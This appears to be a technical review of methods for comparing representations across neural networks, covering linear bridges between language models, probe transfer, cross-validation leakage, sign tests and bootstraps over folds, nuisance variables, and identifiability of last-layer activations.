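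The more candidates there are, the finer the distinctions the test requires. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a related score, the share of ten nearest neighbours on which an image model and a language model agree. The share fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures and captions to choose from to 0.008 with 15 million, because the larger pool contained very close neighbours and the two models differed on which items were closest. Agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable as the pool grew, so a larger pool does not automatically reduce agreement. But a small pool cannot show whether the agreement is fine-grained.

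The baseline for a transferred probe is an AUC of 0.5 or, if the metric is accuracy, the share of the most common class, which may be well over half. A stricter baseline is the score of a classifier that sees only the text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the transferred probes, which detect harmful requests, beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on the prompt set used for training. Their AUC on that set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 when they were moved to a new model. But the set deliberately includes harmless requests with alarming words, so a text-only classifier might do much better on a different set.

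The ceiling for a transferred probe is the score of a probe trained on the target model itself. Researchers often report the share of the ceiling that survives, (AUC − 0.5) / (ceiling − 0.5). Across the task settings of Bakker and Louizos, this share averaged 85% to 99% for models from the same pool. Near the top of the scale such shares look better than they are, because AUC saturates. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* converts AUC into the distance between the two classes' average probe scores, measured in standard deviations:

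d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. If a transferred probe loses a third of that distance, its AUC is still 0.895, which is 84% of the ceiling's margin above chance. On the AUC scale, the transferred probes in that study kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance, and on the d′ scale 65% to 79%.

AUC also does not depend on where the threshold lies. A transferred probe may rank examples well and still put nearly all of them on the same side of its original threshold. Bakker and Louizos report that transfer losses were larger when they counted how many cases a probe caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, which is closer to how a monitoring tool would work.

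When both systems are artificial, R² can in principle reach 1, since a network gives the same activations each time it processes the same input. Brain recordings contain noise that no map can predict, so their maximum R² is lower and has to be estimated. Even for two networks, comparing R² with 1 is less useful than comparing it with the score that the same kind of map achieves between models known to be closely related.

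### Keeping every fitted step inside the training folds

Leakage means that information about the held-out data has influenced the map or the steps before it. *Common pitfalls*, in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, demonstrates the effect on 200 samples with 10,000 random features and random labels, where there is nothing to predict. Choosing the 25 features most associated with the labels before splitting the data gives a test accuracy of 0.76, while choosing them using only the training data gives 0.5.

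That selection used the labels, and few researchers would defend it. Steps that use no labels can also bias the result if they are applied before the data is split. Moscovich and Rosset show by simulation that picking the features with the highest variance before the split, which a standard textbook calls safe, can make a method look considerably better or worse than it is. They also found that seven of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction had preprocessed the full dataset first.

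Their remedy is to treat preprocessing as part of the fitted model. For each fold, one learns the transformation from the training inputs, fits the predictor on the transformed training inputs, and applies both, unchanged, to the held-out inputs. For a bridge, the transformation includes both models' column means, PCA directions and any rescaling.

The same rule applies to choosing the layers, ridge penalty and number of dimensions. Researchers usually make these choices with nested cross-validation, as Feghhi and colleagues did. They split each training portion again to compare the options, and use the outer held-out fold only to compute the final score.

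In the first version of their analysis, Gabriel and colleagues fitted the rotations on the training folds only, but fitted PCA on all the inputs. Correcting this lowered retrieval by 0.007 to 0.019. That is much less than the difference between the methods they were comparing, but they could not have known this without running the corrected version.

### Five models in a common space

The five models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-1B and Mamba-1.4B, each from a different developer. Gabriel and colleagues wrote 200 short inputs, 20 in each of ten categories, including facts, questions, emotional text, grammatical nonsense, source code and text in other languages. They later wrote 200 new inputs in the same categories. Most analyses exclude source code and text in other languages, which lie far from everything else in every model, leaving 160 inputs per set.

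They compared 20 pairwise linear maps with the common space built by Generalized Procrustes Analysis. Each fold used 128 inputs for fitting and held out 32 for retrieval, so chance was 1/32, or about 0.03.

| Layers | Common space, 100 dimensions | Pairwise linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, set 1 | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| Final layer, set 2 | 0.928 | 0.854 |
| 25% to 75% of depth, set 1 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.56 to 0.67 |

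At the final layer, the common space scored best on both sets. Its 20 scores on the first set were between 0.77 and 0.99, and the scores for the two directions of a pair differed by at most 0.06, compared with up to 0.16 for the pairwise maps. In the middle layers, the linear maps did better. Gabriel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rigidity of rotations, which helps only where the models have converged.

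That explanation is plausible, but the two methods differ in other ways. The pairwise maps were fit without a regularization penalty, so they were bound to overfit, and ridge regression might have narrowed the gap at the final layer. The common space also used data from all five models at once.

If a map conveyed only an input's category, and retrieval picked at random among the held-out inputs in that category, retrieval would be right about 8 times in 32, or 0.25. The final-layer scores are far above that, but the common space's lowest middle-layer score, 0.26, is barely higher. Even a high score may not reflect shared processing. The common space scored 0.99 at the embedding layer, where the models have only looked up their tokens. Gabriel and colleagues attribute this to shared vocabulary and don't count it as evidence of shared processing. The score shows that knowing which words a text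 contains is enough to identify it in a pool of 32.

They also tested the space on kinds of text that were not used to fit it, with ten inputs of each kind and a chance level of 0.10. Commands and bare lists scored 0.90, but mathematical expressions scored only 0.30. To check whether digits caused the low score, they wrote ordinary prose full of numbers, which scored 0.81, and notation with many symbols and fewer numerals, which scored 0.24. The cause therefore seems to be symbolic notation. Code and foreign-language text also scored poorly at first. Including them in the fitting data raised their held-out score from 0.45 to 0.84 and lowered the other categories' scores by only 0.02. At least for those two kinds of text, then, the models did correspond, and the original fit missed it because it lacked examples.

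Gabriel and colleagues first compared the models by category, averaging the inputs in each one and measuring whether the models agreed on which categories were similar. Across the eight prose categories, the agreement was 0.808 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this turned out to be weak evidence of shared structure. When they shuffled the category labels within each model, the agreement still averaged 0.627, and the real value was higher than only 95.2% of the shuffled ones. They suggest that models agree even on random groups of texts because all models respond to things like word length and rarity. Agreement on the distances between individual inputs was lower, at 0.64, but it is much stronger evidence because its shuffled average was zero.

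In the other result, a question's position in the common space seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly, but the space's separation of arithmetic from factual questions is enough to explain this. For 89.6% of 48 questions, the nearest neighbour had the same outcome, against 50% under shuffling. Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of the 24 factual ones correctly, so two questions of the same type usually had the same outcome. Among the factual questions alone, the match was 83.3% against 77.3% under shuffling, a difference that could easily be chance. With only three wrong answers in that group, the test could hardly have detected a real effect, and Gabriel and colleagues say only that they found none.

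The retrieval result is fairly well supported, since it also held on a second set of inputs. But the same people wrote both sets, and all five models are small.

### Bridges between Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia

An independent researcher, new to the field, obtained a much gloomier picture in 2026 with six models of similar size: two from the Llama family, two Pythia models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researcher first compared how the models relate 10,000 general texts to one another, using centred kernel alignment (CKA) with a correction that removes its upward bias. On this measure 0 is what unrelated activations should give and 1 is a perfect match. For the four pairs from different families, the best of 81 layer pairs (nine depths in each model) reached 0.18 to 0.22, and the average was 0.05 to 0.11. None of 500 shuffles did as well, so the similarity is real but weak. The two Llama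 models reached 0.91 at best and 0.61 on average. (Their best match was at the very first layer, which is unsurprising for models that share a tokenizer.)

The researcher then used linear bridges to carry probes from Gemma to Qwen and from the smaller Llama to the larger. The researcher fitted one set of bridges on the general texts and another on the task's texts. The general-text bridges are the stricter test because they have to work on a kind of text they were not fitted on.

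| Probe accuracy after transfer | Gemma to Qwen, general text | Gemma to Qwen, task text | Llama to Llama, general text | Llama to Llama, task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 71.3% | 50.2% | about 97% | about the same |
| Positive or negative review | near 50% | near 50% | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Toxic or benign | 63.6% | 58.9% | 73.9% | 77.0% |

Within the Llama family, bridges fitted on the task's own texts did as well as those fitted on general text, or better, as expected. Between Gemma and Qwen they did worse, and on news topics they fell to chance. The two models must still share some structure for sports news, because the general-text bridge reached 71.3%. The fit probably failed. If the task supplied far fewer texts than the 10,000 general ones, the map may have overfitted.

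In a harder test, the transferred probe had to predict the next token. Between the Llama models, the best bridge reached 58.9% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for a probe trained on the larger model itself. Low-rank maps did worse, with 19.1% at rank 4 and 51.2% at rank 256, so this task needs many directions. Gemma and Qwen have different tokenizers, so the researcher matched their tokens by spelling and kept the 500 most frequent. The transferred probe was right 4.9% of the time. The researcher estimated a ceiling of 10.3% from how often the two models' predictions agree in the same context.

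That ceiling looks suspiciously low. Probes trained directly on Gemma and Qwen were right 66.8% and 75.3% of the time. If both figures refer to the same next tokens, the two probes must agree on at least 42% of them (66.8 + 75.3 − 100), not 10.3%. The positions or labels were therefore probably mismatched between the models, in which case no bridge could have done well. The floor is a problem too, because punctuation and words like "the" are so common among the 500 tokens that always guessing the most frequent one might also score around 5%. When a prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the top five guesses, the bridge reached 18.0% against a ceiling of 20.2%.

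An easier version, predicting only the next word's part of speech, gave scores of 25% to 30% between Gemma and Qwen, compared with 37.8% for Qwen's own probe. The 4.9% is therefore weak evidence that the models differ in detail. The results for reviews and toxicity are more informative because they don't depend on matching tokens, but they come from only one pair of models.

### How both pictures can be true

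The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason for the contrast. All the models have between one and three billion parameters, and both studies use Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-1.4B, although the independent researcher never paired those two.

The scores differ greatly in what they require. To find the right text among 32, a mapped activation only has to be closer to that text than to 31 others, most of them from other categories. Predicting the next token requires the details that distinguish one continuation from another. Retrieval can also be good when CKA is only 0.2, because CKA compares the activations as they are, while a fitted map can stretch the directions that matter and shrink those that don't. In a study by Cárdenas Piepereit, the three pairs of models with 45% to 50% retrieval had CKA values of only 0.16 to 0.42 in their middle layers.

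CKA can also mislead by itself. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 and found a CKA of about 0.01 in the trained models' middle layers, but 0.81 when both models were untrained. A measure based on nearest neighbours scored the trained models higher, which makes more sense. CKA probably gave the reverse because a few coordinates with enormous values dominate it in trained models. The same effect could have lowered the CKA values between families, though nobody has checked this for the six models in question.

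Pooling is another difference. Gabriel and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens of a text, while predicting the next token requires the activation at a single position. Averaging preserves much of the information about which words occurred and what the text was about, but blurs the rest. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compared language models with vision models and found that averaging over generated tokens gave higher agreement than any single token did, under both CKA and neighbour overlap. We should therefore expect averaged activations to look more alike across models, even if the models handle individual tokens quite differently.

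The held-out data also differed. The scores of 0.91 to 0.93 are for new texts in the same categories and by the same writers as the fitting data. The general-text bridges were tested on news, reviews and toxic statements after training on a broad mixture of other text. When Gabriel and colleagues tested on comparably different text, such as code, foreign languages or notation, their scores dropped to between 0.24 and 0.36.

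The two sets of results are compatible on most points. Small models from different builders share enough structure that a simple map can be used to identify which of a few dozen short texts the source model was given, but there is much less evidence that such a map works for finer distinctions or unfamiliar text. The results differ on the final layers. Gabriel and colleagues found that the models' distances between texts agreed better at the final layer than in the middle of the network, whereas the independent researcher found that CKA between model families peaked in the late layers and then fell sharply over the last few. Pooling might explain this difference, since the last layers prepare a prediction at each position and averaging could hide how much those predictions differ. Computing both measures on the same activations, with and without averaging, would settle the question.

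## Support across folds: the sign test and the bootstrap

Cross-validation gives one score per fold, often for only five or ten folds. A positive average could come from a consistent effect, one unusual fold, or luck. Researchers often use a sign test and a bootstrap interval to tell these apart. Both are easiest to follow with fold gaps, the differences in mean bridge score between two conditions on each held-out fold. If the bridge carries no information about the conditions, a gap should be negative about as often as it is positive.

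### The exact sign test

Suppose each fold gap has an even chance of being positive and the folds are independent. The chance that all K gaps are positive is then ½ × ½ × … = 1/2^K, which is the one-sided p-value when every fold is positive. If only m of the K folds are positive, the p-value is the chance of m or more heads in K fair coin flips:

p = [C(K, m) + C(K, m+1) + … + C(K, K)] / 2^K,

where C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m folds out of K. For four positive folds out of five, this is (5 + 1)/32 = 0.19.

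| Folds | p if all are positive | p if all but one are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.011 |

These values assume that the researcher predicted the direction in advance. Without that prediction they double, so even five positive folds out of five give a p-value of 0.063. The same calculation works for any paired comparison. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* reports a test in which an add-on module changed the outcome on eight of 79 hard questions, seven for the better and one for the worse. The two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.035 = 0.070.

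With five folds, 0.031 is the smallest p-value the test can give, and a single negative fold raises it to 0.19. The test can therefore easily miss a real effect. If the gap were positive in 90% of all mice, all five gaps would be positive only 59% of the time. With ten mice, p would stay below 0.05 even if one gap were negative, and the test would reach that threshold about 74% of the time.

The sign test ignores the size of the gaps, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. This protects it against outliers, but it can't show how large the effect is.

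### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap is meant to show how much an average might vary from sample to sample. The researcher draws K values at random with replacement from the K observed gaps, so some gaps can appear several times and others not at all, and then averages the values drawn. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

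With five folds, the bootstrap has only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, so a computer can list them all instead of sampling at random.

The average of a bootstrap draw can't be smaller than the smallest observed gap. If all five gaps are positive, all 3,125 averages are positive too, so the whole interval lies above zero, however small the gaps are. In that case, the interval adds nothing to the sign test as evidence about direction.

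A bootstrap interval over five folds can also be misleading. A 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero only 5% of the time. But if there is no true difference, and the five gaps are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they all have the same sign with probability 2/32, or 6.25%, and the interval excludes zero whenever they do. It can also exclude zero when one gap is slightly negative, which raises the error rate further. The bootstrap works much better with hundreds of independent values, because the sample then represents the population reasonably well.

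### Five mice

In *ATLAS*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) scored recordings from mouse frontal cortex with a family of directions they had defined in a language model, holding out one mouse per fold. They used the mouse rather than the row of data as the unit of analysis, which is the right choice if the claim is about mice.

| Fold | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.543 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 0.694 |
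| 3 | 4.77 | 0.780 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 11.58 | 1.000 |

They report a mean gap of 4.50, a sign test p-value of 0.031 and a bootstrap interval of 1.99 to 8.22. The p-value is correct for five positive folds out of five. The printed gaps average 4.48, and listing all 3,125 possible bootstrap draws gives an interval of 1.94 to 8.22. A first gap of about 2.2 instead of the printed 2.07 would reproduce both the reported mean and interval, so a small misprint probably explains the difference.

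The interval's lower limit is close to 2 because most of the four smaller gaps are close to 2. The upper limit comes from a draw that contains the fifth mouse three times, along with one gap of 4.77 and one of 1.58. About a third of draws leave the fifth mouse out, so the interval's width depends mainly on how often that mouse appears.

A t interval is the usual alternative for a small sample. It allows for the fact that the spread, too, has to be estimated from the same few values. The five gaps have a standard deviation of 4.16, so the standard error of their mean is 4.16/√5 = 1.86. For five values the multiplier is 2.78, and the interval is

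4.48 ± 2.78 × 1.86, or about −0.7 to 9.6.

This includes zero, but that isn't good evidence that the true gap is zero. The interval is wide because the fifth gap, which is positive, is so large. The t interval for the other four gaps runs from about 0.4 to 5.0. The t interval also assumes that the gaps are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with a value like 11.58 among them. Five values are too few to settle the matter, and the gaps themselves are more informative than either interval.

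Seneque and colleagues conclude from the interval and the sign test that the positive result does not rest on one anomalous fold. The other four gaps are also positive, so this holds for the direction of the result. But its size depends heavily on the fifth mouse, which contributes more than half of the total. Without it, the mean gap falls from about 4.5 to 2.7. The AUCs follow the same pattern, since the fifth mouse's scores separate the two conditions perfectly, while those of the first and fourth barely do better than chance.

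The p-value of 0.03125 also doesn't account for the choice among the three spans that Seneque and colleagues scored. Each span is tied to a different part of the language model's output: its reasoning, its late reasoning or its answer. The five gaps above are for late reasoning, which they chose because it best met their structural criteria. Reasoning had a larger mean gap, 6.71, and its gap was also positive in all five mice. A simple correction for having three candidates multiplies the p-value by three, giving 3 × 0.03125 = 0.094.

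This correction is probably too strict. Results for three spans in the same mice are unlikely to be independent, and no correction would be needed if the span had been fixed before anyone saw the held-out scores. However, Seneque and colleagues do not explicitly list the span among the choices they froze in advance. With five folds, no result could have remained significant after the correction, whereas six positive folds out of six would have given a corrected p-value of 0.047.

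Seneque and colleagues also report that all 15 fold averages for the reasoning span were positive. If the averages were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen only once in 32,768 tries. But the averages come from closely related versions of the same analysis, with five folds each, and the researchers warn against treating them as many independent recurrences.

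### Overlapping training sets

The sign test assumes independent folds, and cross-validation usually violates this assumption. With five equal folds, each map is fitted on four of them, so any two maps share three quarters of their training data. With ten folds, they share eight ninths. If the shared data happen to produce unusually good maps, several folds will score well together.

Dependence between folds can make the sign test's p-value much too small. Suppose each of the five fold gaps is its own random number minus a random number common to all five, with all six drawn independently from the same distribution. Any two gaps then have a correlation of 0.5. All five gaps are positive exactly when the common number is the smallest of the six, which has a probability of one in six, or about 0.17. The sign test would still give a p-value of 0.031. This is only an illustration, because nobody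 knows the correlation between the ATLAS folds. The directions came from a language model and did not depend on the mice, which removes one source of dependence. But the scoring also used an atlas built from training data, and if Seneque and colleagues rebuilt it for each fold, any two folds shared three of their four training mice.

This problem doesn't arise if nothing is refitted between folds. For example, a researcher who freezes a map and then tests it on five new, independent subjects can use the sign test unchanged.

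Statisticians have studied the same problem for the average error in cross-validation. Write e₁, …, e_n for the errors on n held-out data points in K folds. Three numbers determine the variance of their average: the variance a₁ of a single error, the covariance a₂ between two errors in the same fold, and the covariance a₃ between two errors in different folds. The formula is

Var(ē) = [a₁ + (n/K − 1)·a₂ + (n − n/K)·a₃] / n.

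The usual standard error keeps only the first term. With 90 points in ten folds, the bracket is a₁ + 8a₂ + 81a₃. Even if a₃ is 1% of a₁, it increases the variance by 81%, because each point has 81 others in different folds.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance from a single run of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution. Estimating the three numbers from the data and correcting the formula therefore can't give an unbiased estimate in general. The example with the common random number shows the difficulty. That number moves all the folds up or down together, so it does not affect the differences between them.

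Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 data points with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, and fitted a penalised classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. The usual intervals, meant to miss the true error 10% of the time, missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide. A bridge fitted on a few hundred prompts also has far more features than data points, so we have good reason to expect a similar problem, although the factor will vary.

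Their remedy, nested cross-validation, estimates the error of the cross-validation estimate. The nested procedure that researchers use to choose layers and penalties has a different purpose. This method sets one fold aside, runs ordinary cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the average error on the held-out fold. The squared difference contains the error of the cross-validation estimate plus the noise in the held-out average. The method can estimate that noise and subtract it because, once the model is fixed, the errors on independent held-out points are independent. It then averages the result over many random splits. In many of their examples, the resulting intervals missed about as often as they should.

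Nested cross-validation requires a large number of model fits. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this for penalized methods, including ridge regression, so it may be useful for linear bridges. But nested cross-validation doesn't make up for a shortage of subjects. It assumes independent data points, and if each point is a mouse, five mice leave very little to resample.

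Another remedy is to split the data in half and run cross-validation separately in each half, which makes the two results independent. Bates and colleagues note that the resulting standard error is usually much too large, because each model is fitted on less than half of the data. Large-sample theory also gives valid intervals under certain conditions, but Bates and colleagues consider it unclear whether those conditions hold for small samples with many features.

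Cross-validation is also less informative about a particular map than one might expect. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the true error of the model fitted on the full data, conditional on the inputs. An estimate from a second dataset with the same inputs and new noise would be just as informative about that model. Cross-validation gives a good estimate of the average error of models fitted in the same way on other samples. A good cross-validated score therefore supports the claim that bridges of this kind work between two networks. A researcher who plans to use one particular bridge, for example to monitor a model, should test that bridge on fresh data.

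### What has to be sampled afresh

The unit of inference is the thing a researcher must sample afresh for a result to generalise. For a claim about new prompts, the unit is the prompt, or the topic if prompts are grouped by topic. For a claim about mice, it is the mouse, and for a claim about language models in general, it is the trained model. Splitting the same data into more folds adds no units. A sign test across ten folds could give a p-value of 0.001 even if all the data came from five mice.

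Researchers test most bridges between language models on folds of prompts. The scores are evidence only about new prompts for the models already in the study, no matter how many folds the researchers use.

Testing many pairs of models provides less evidence than the same number of independent tests, because the pairs share models. If all 20 ordered pairs of the five small models that Gabriel and colleagues compared beat their baseline, a sign test that treated the pairs as independent would give a p-value of about one in a million. But each model appears in eight of the 20 pairs, so one unusual model affects 40% of the scores. Five models yield only two pairs with no model in common, and if both results are positive, the p-value is 0.25. Reaching 0.031 with separate pairs would take ten models. Using only separate pairs discards a lot of information and is stricter than necessary, but treating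 all 20 results as independent is clearly wrong.

Even the number of models can overstate the number of independent units. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* compares seven models that process video, sound and text, and acknowledges that they are not all independent. Two differ only in the last stage of training, and another two are different sizes of the same model. That leaves five families, two of which are successive generations of Qwen-Omni.

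The same paper shows how the choice of unit affects a bootstrap. It measures how well each model predicts brain activity in 1,000 regions of the cortex, and resamples regions to put intervals around the averages. The paper describes these intervals as too narrow, because neighbouring regions have correlated activity and all the scores come from one set of episodes. The intervals also do not account for how the scores would change with new viewers or a different television series.

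Another of its analyses handles dependence better. It compares add-on modules trained with labels derived from brain data against otherwise identical modules that start from random values. Across three models and five benchmarks, the brain-trained modules won 14 of the 15 comparisons and tied the other. Leaving out the tie, an ordinary sign test would give a p-value of 1/2¹⁴, or 0.00006. But the three models answered the same questions, so an unusual set of questions could favour the brain-trained modules in all three.

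To allow for this, the researchers recorded, for each question and model, whether only the brain-trained module answered correctly (+1), only the random one did (−1), or the two tied (0). They then flipped the signs of these values at random, using the same flip for a given question in all three models, and counted how many of the 15 comparisons were positive. Over 100,000 repetitions, the p-value was 0.00032, about five times that of the ordinary sign test. The result is still strong, but it applies to new questions for these three models, which are too few to give a useful p-value about models in general.

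### Shifting a time series instead of shuffling it

Dependence also affects the baseline from shuffling the inputs. Consecutive moments of a film or tokens of a document resemble one another, and two slowly changing signals can line up well by accident. Shuffling the inputs individually removes the slow changes, so the shuffled scores cluster too tightly around zero and an accidental match looks significant.

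To see roughly how large this effect is, suppose two unrelated signals are recorded at 13,383 points. If the points were independent, the correlation between the signals would typically be about 1/√13,383 ≈ 0.009. If each signal instead stayed constant for ten points at a time, it would have only about 1,338 independent values, and the typical correlation would be 0.027, about three times as large.

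A circular shift avoids the problem. The researcher slides one model's entire series along by some number of time points and moves the part that runs off the end back to the beginning. This preserves each feature's slow changes and the relations among features within each model, and disrupts only the timing between the two models.

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* uses this test for features from sparse autoencoders trained on three of its models, recorded at 13,383 time points of the sitcom *Friends*. For each pair of models, the researchers took 184 to 190 features per model that followed brain activity, matched them one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, and found average absolute correlations of 0.51 to 0.53.

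They then shifted one model's series by every whole number of points from 670 to 12,713, which makes 12,044 shifts. They left out shorter and longer shifts because those would leave the two series almost aligned. At each shift they computed the best matching again. Choosing the best partner for each feature raises the correlation even between unrelated series, so the baseline has to include the same advantage. The highest average at any shift was about 0.04. The unshifted series counts as one of the possibilities, so the p-value is 1/12,045 for each pair of models, or 3/12,045 after correction for three pairs.

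Neighbouring shifts give similar results, so the 12,044 shifts are equivalent to fewer independent trials. The test also assumes that the series behave much the same way throughout, which is only approximately true of a sitcom. The thirteenfold difference between the real and shifted averages is therefore more convincing than the exact p-value, and accidental alignment of slow signals is very unlikely to explain it.

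In every model, the researchers chose features that followed the same brain recordings, so some correlation between models was to be expected. The shifts do not repeat that selection, but it probably accounts for only part of the match. If two features each correlated at 0.4 with the same brain signal and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The paper also matched random sets of other features, which reached only about 0.04. That comparison is less informative than it looks because each random set contains only 1% to 2% of a model's features. Even if every feature had a perfect counterpart in the other model, the counterpart would rarely be in the other random set.

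## Why a map can predict well without shared structure

The argument from a good bridge to shared structure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The bridge predicts held-out activations better than chance.
2. Only shared structure could explain that.
3. Therefore the two networks share structure.

Held-out data, shuffled pairs and tests across folds address premise 1 but not premise 2, because a score can be stable and far above chance for reasons other than shared structure. Both networks receive the same inputs, and they may produce nearly the same outputs. The map may be flexible enough to connect networks with quite different organisation, or a few dominant directions may account for most of the score.

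### Shared input

Suppose two models each encode sentence length, with variance 9, and one other feature, with variance 1. The models' other features are unrelated to each other. This example uses four sentences, with length given as a deviation from the mean.

| Sentence | Source (length, feature a) | Target (length, feature b) | Best linear prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 |
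| 2 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | 1 |

The target's total variance is 9 + 1 = 10 and the map's error is 1, so R² is 0.9. With plenty of data, every fold gives about 0.9, because every fold contains long and short sentences. Ten positive folds out of ten give a sign test p-value of 0.001, and the bootstrap interval is narrow and close to 0.9. Shuffled pairs score near zero, since shuffling breaks the match in length too. CKA is no better as a safeguard, because it is 81/82, or about 0.99, for these two models.

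To remove length, the researcher regresses every column of both tables on it, using the training data, and fits the bridge to what is left. In the source only feature a remains, in the target only feature b, and the bridge explains 0% of the variance. (On real held-out data the score would usually be slightly negative.)

Both models do represent length, so the original score reflected a real similarity. But a program that counts words would have passed the same test, even though it doesn't process sentences the way a language model does.

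For language models, the most important variable of this kind is the current token. According to *Linear operators between language model families*, a public collection of fitted maps, token identity dominates the residual stream so strongly that raw R² is high even for unrelated models. The collection therefore uses a "residual R²", which counts only the improvement from adding the source model's activations to a regression on the current token. In the sentence-length example, the equivalent baseline is a regression on length, which already explains 90% of the variance. The source adds nothing, so the residual R² is 0.

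A single linear map for all layers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 reached a residual R² of 0.437, compared with 0.039 when the source model had random weights. So the map predicts a good deal of variance beyond what the current token explains, and nearly all of it depends on training. However, the two models' representations differ in shape, because a rotation explained only 0.22 of the variance, while an unrestricted linear map explained 0.46. The correspondence also depends on the kind of text, since the score fell from 0.440 on web text to 0.172 on code without refitting.

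The baseline has variables only for frequent tokens, so the identity of rare ones can still help the map predict. It also ignores earlier tokens, which both models receive. The random-weight result makes this second gap less worrying, because an untrained transformer also mixes information from earlier tokens into the stream, and that evidently did little to help the linear map.

Similarity measures without a fitted map have the same problem. Similar pictures produce similar activations in almost any network, trained or not. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between two image networks with random weights. Regressing the similarities among the input pictures out of each network's similarities lowered the CKA to 0.43.

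Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised language models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture. This result is a good reason not to attribute a high CKA to learning. It is weaker evidence that training makes models less alike, because a few very large coordinates can lower CKA in trained models, as the comparison of Qwen2 with FLAN-T5 suggested.

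Removing nuisance variables and testing untrained networks have different weaknesses. A regression removes only the linear effects of the variables someone thought to list. It can also remove real agreement between the models. Longer sentences tend to have more complex grammar, for example, so removing length also removes part of any real agreement about grammar. Comparing against an untrained network requires no list, because that network has the same inputs, tokenizer and architecture and lacks only what training adds. But training may have taught both models to amplify something trivial, such as word frequency, and a map between them would then easily beat the untrained control even if they shared little else. The choice of questions can also introduce nuisance variables, as with Pythia's arithmetic and factual questions.

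### Shared output

Two good language models assign similar probabilities to the next token. Identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations, gives conditions under which these similar probabilities alone make the models' last-layer activations linearly related.

Let f(x) be the last activation for input x, with width M, and let g(y) be the vector that the model multiplies it by to get the score, or logit, of token y. Then

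p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities the denominator cancels, which leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Now take a second model, f′ and g′, with the same tokens and width, and suppose it gives exactly the same probabilities. Choose M tokens besides y₀ and put their differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences into L′. Since the left-hand sides agree, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. If L is invertible, then

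f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x),

which is a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. The theorem's diversity condition, that the activations and the token differences each span all M dimensions, guarantees that a suitable L exists and that the map has an inverse. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that language models may satisfy it easily. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens, far more than its width.

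The derivation does not involve the layers below the last one, so two models could compute their predictions in entirely different ways and still have a perfect linear map between their last-layer representations. This supports the caution in *Ventriloquist LLMs* about matches in the last one or two layers.

But separately trained models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that near agreement doesn't guarantee shared structure. They measured the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Outputs that both models rate as very unlikely therefore add little to the divergence. Suppose two image classifiers both assign nearly all their probability to "truck" for a picture, but one ranks "ship" second and the other ranks "horse" second. This disagreement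 barely affects the KL divergence, but it changes where the truck pictures lie relative to the other classes.

The proof builds pairs of models of this kind and lengthens the vectors g(y), which makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The activations did not change, and their mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. Mean canonical correlation is the average correlation between the most strongly correlated pairs of directions in the two models, so it equals 1 when an invertible linear map connects the activations.

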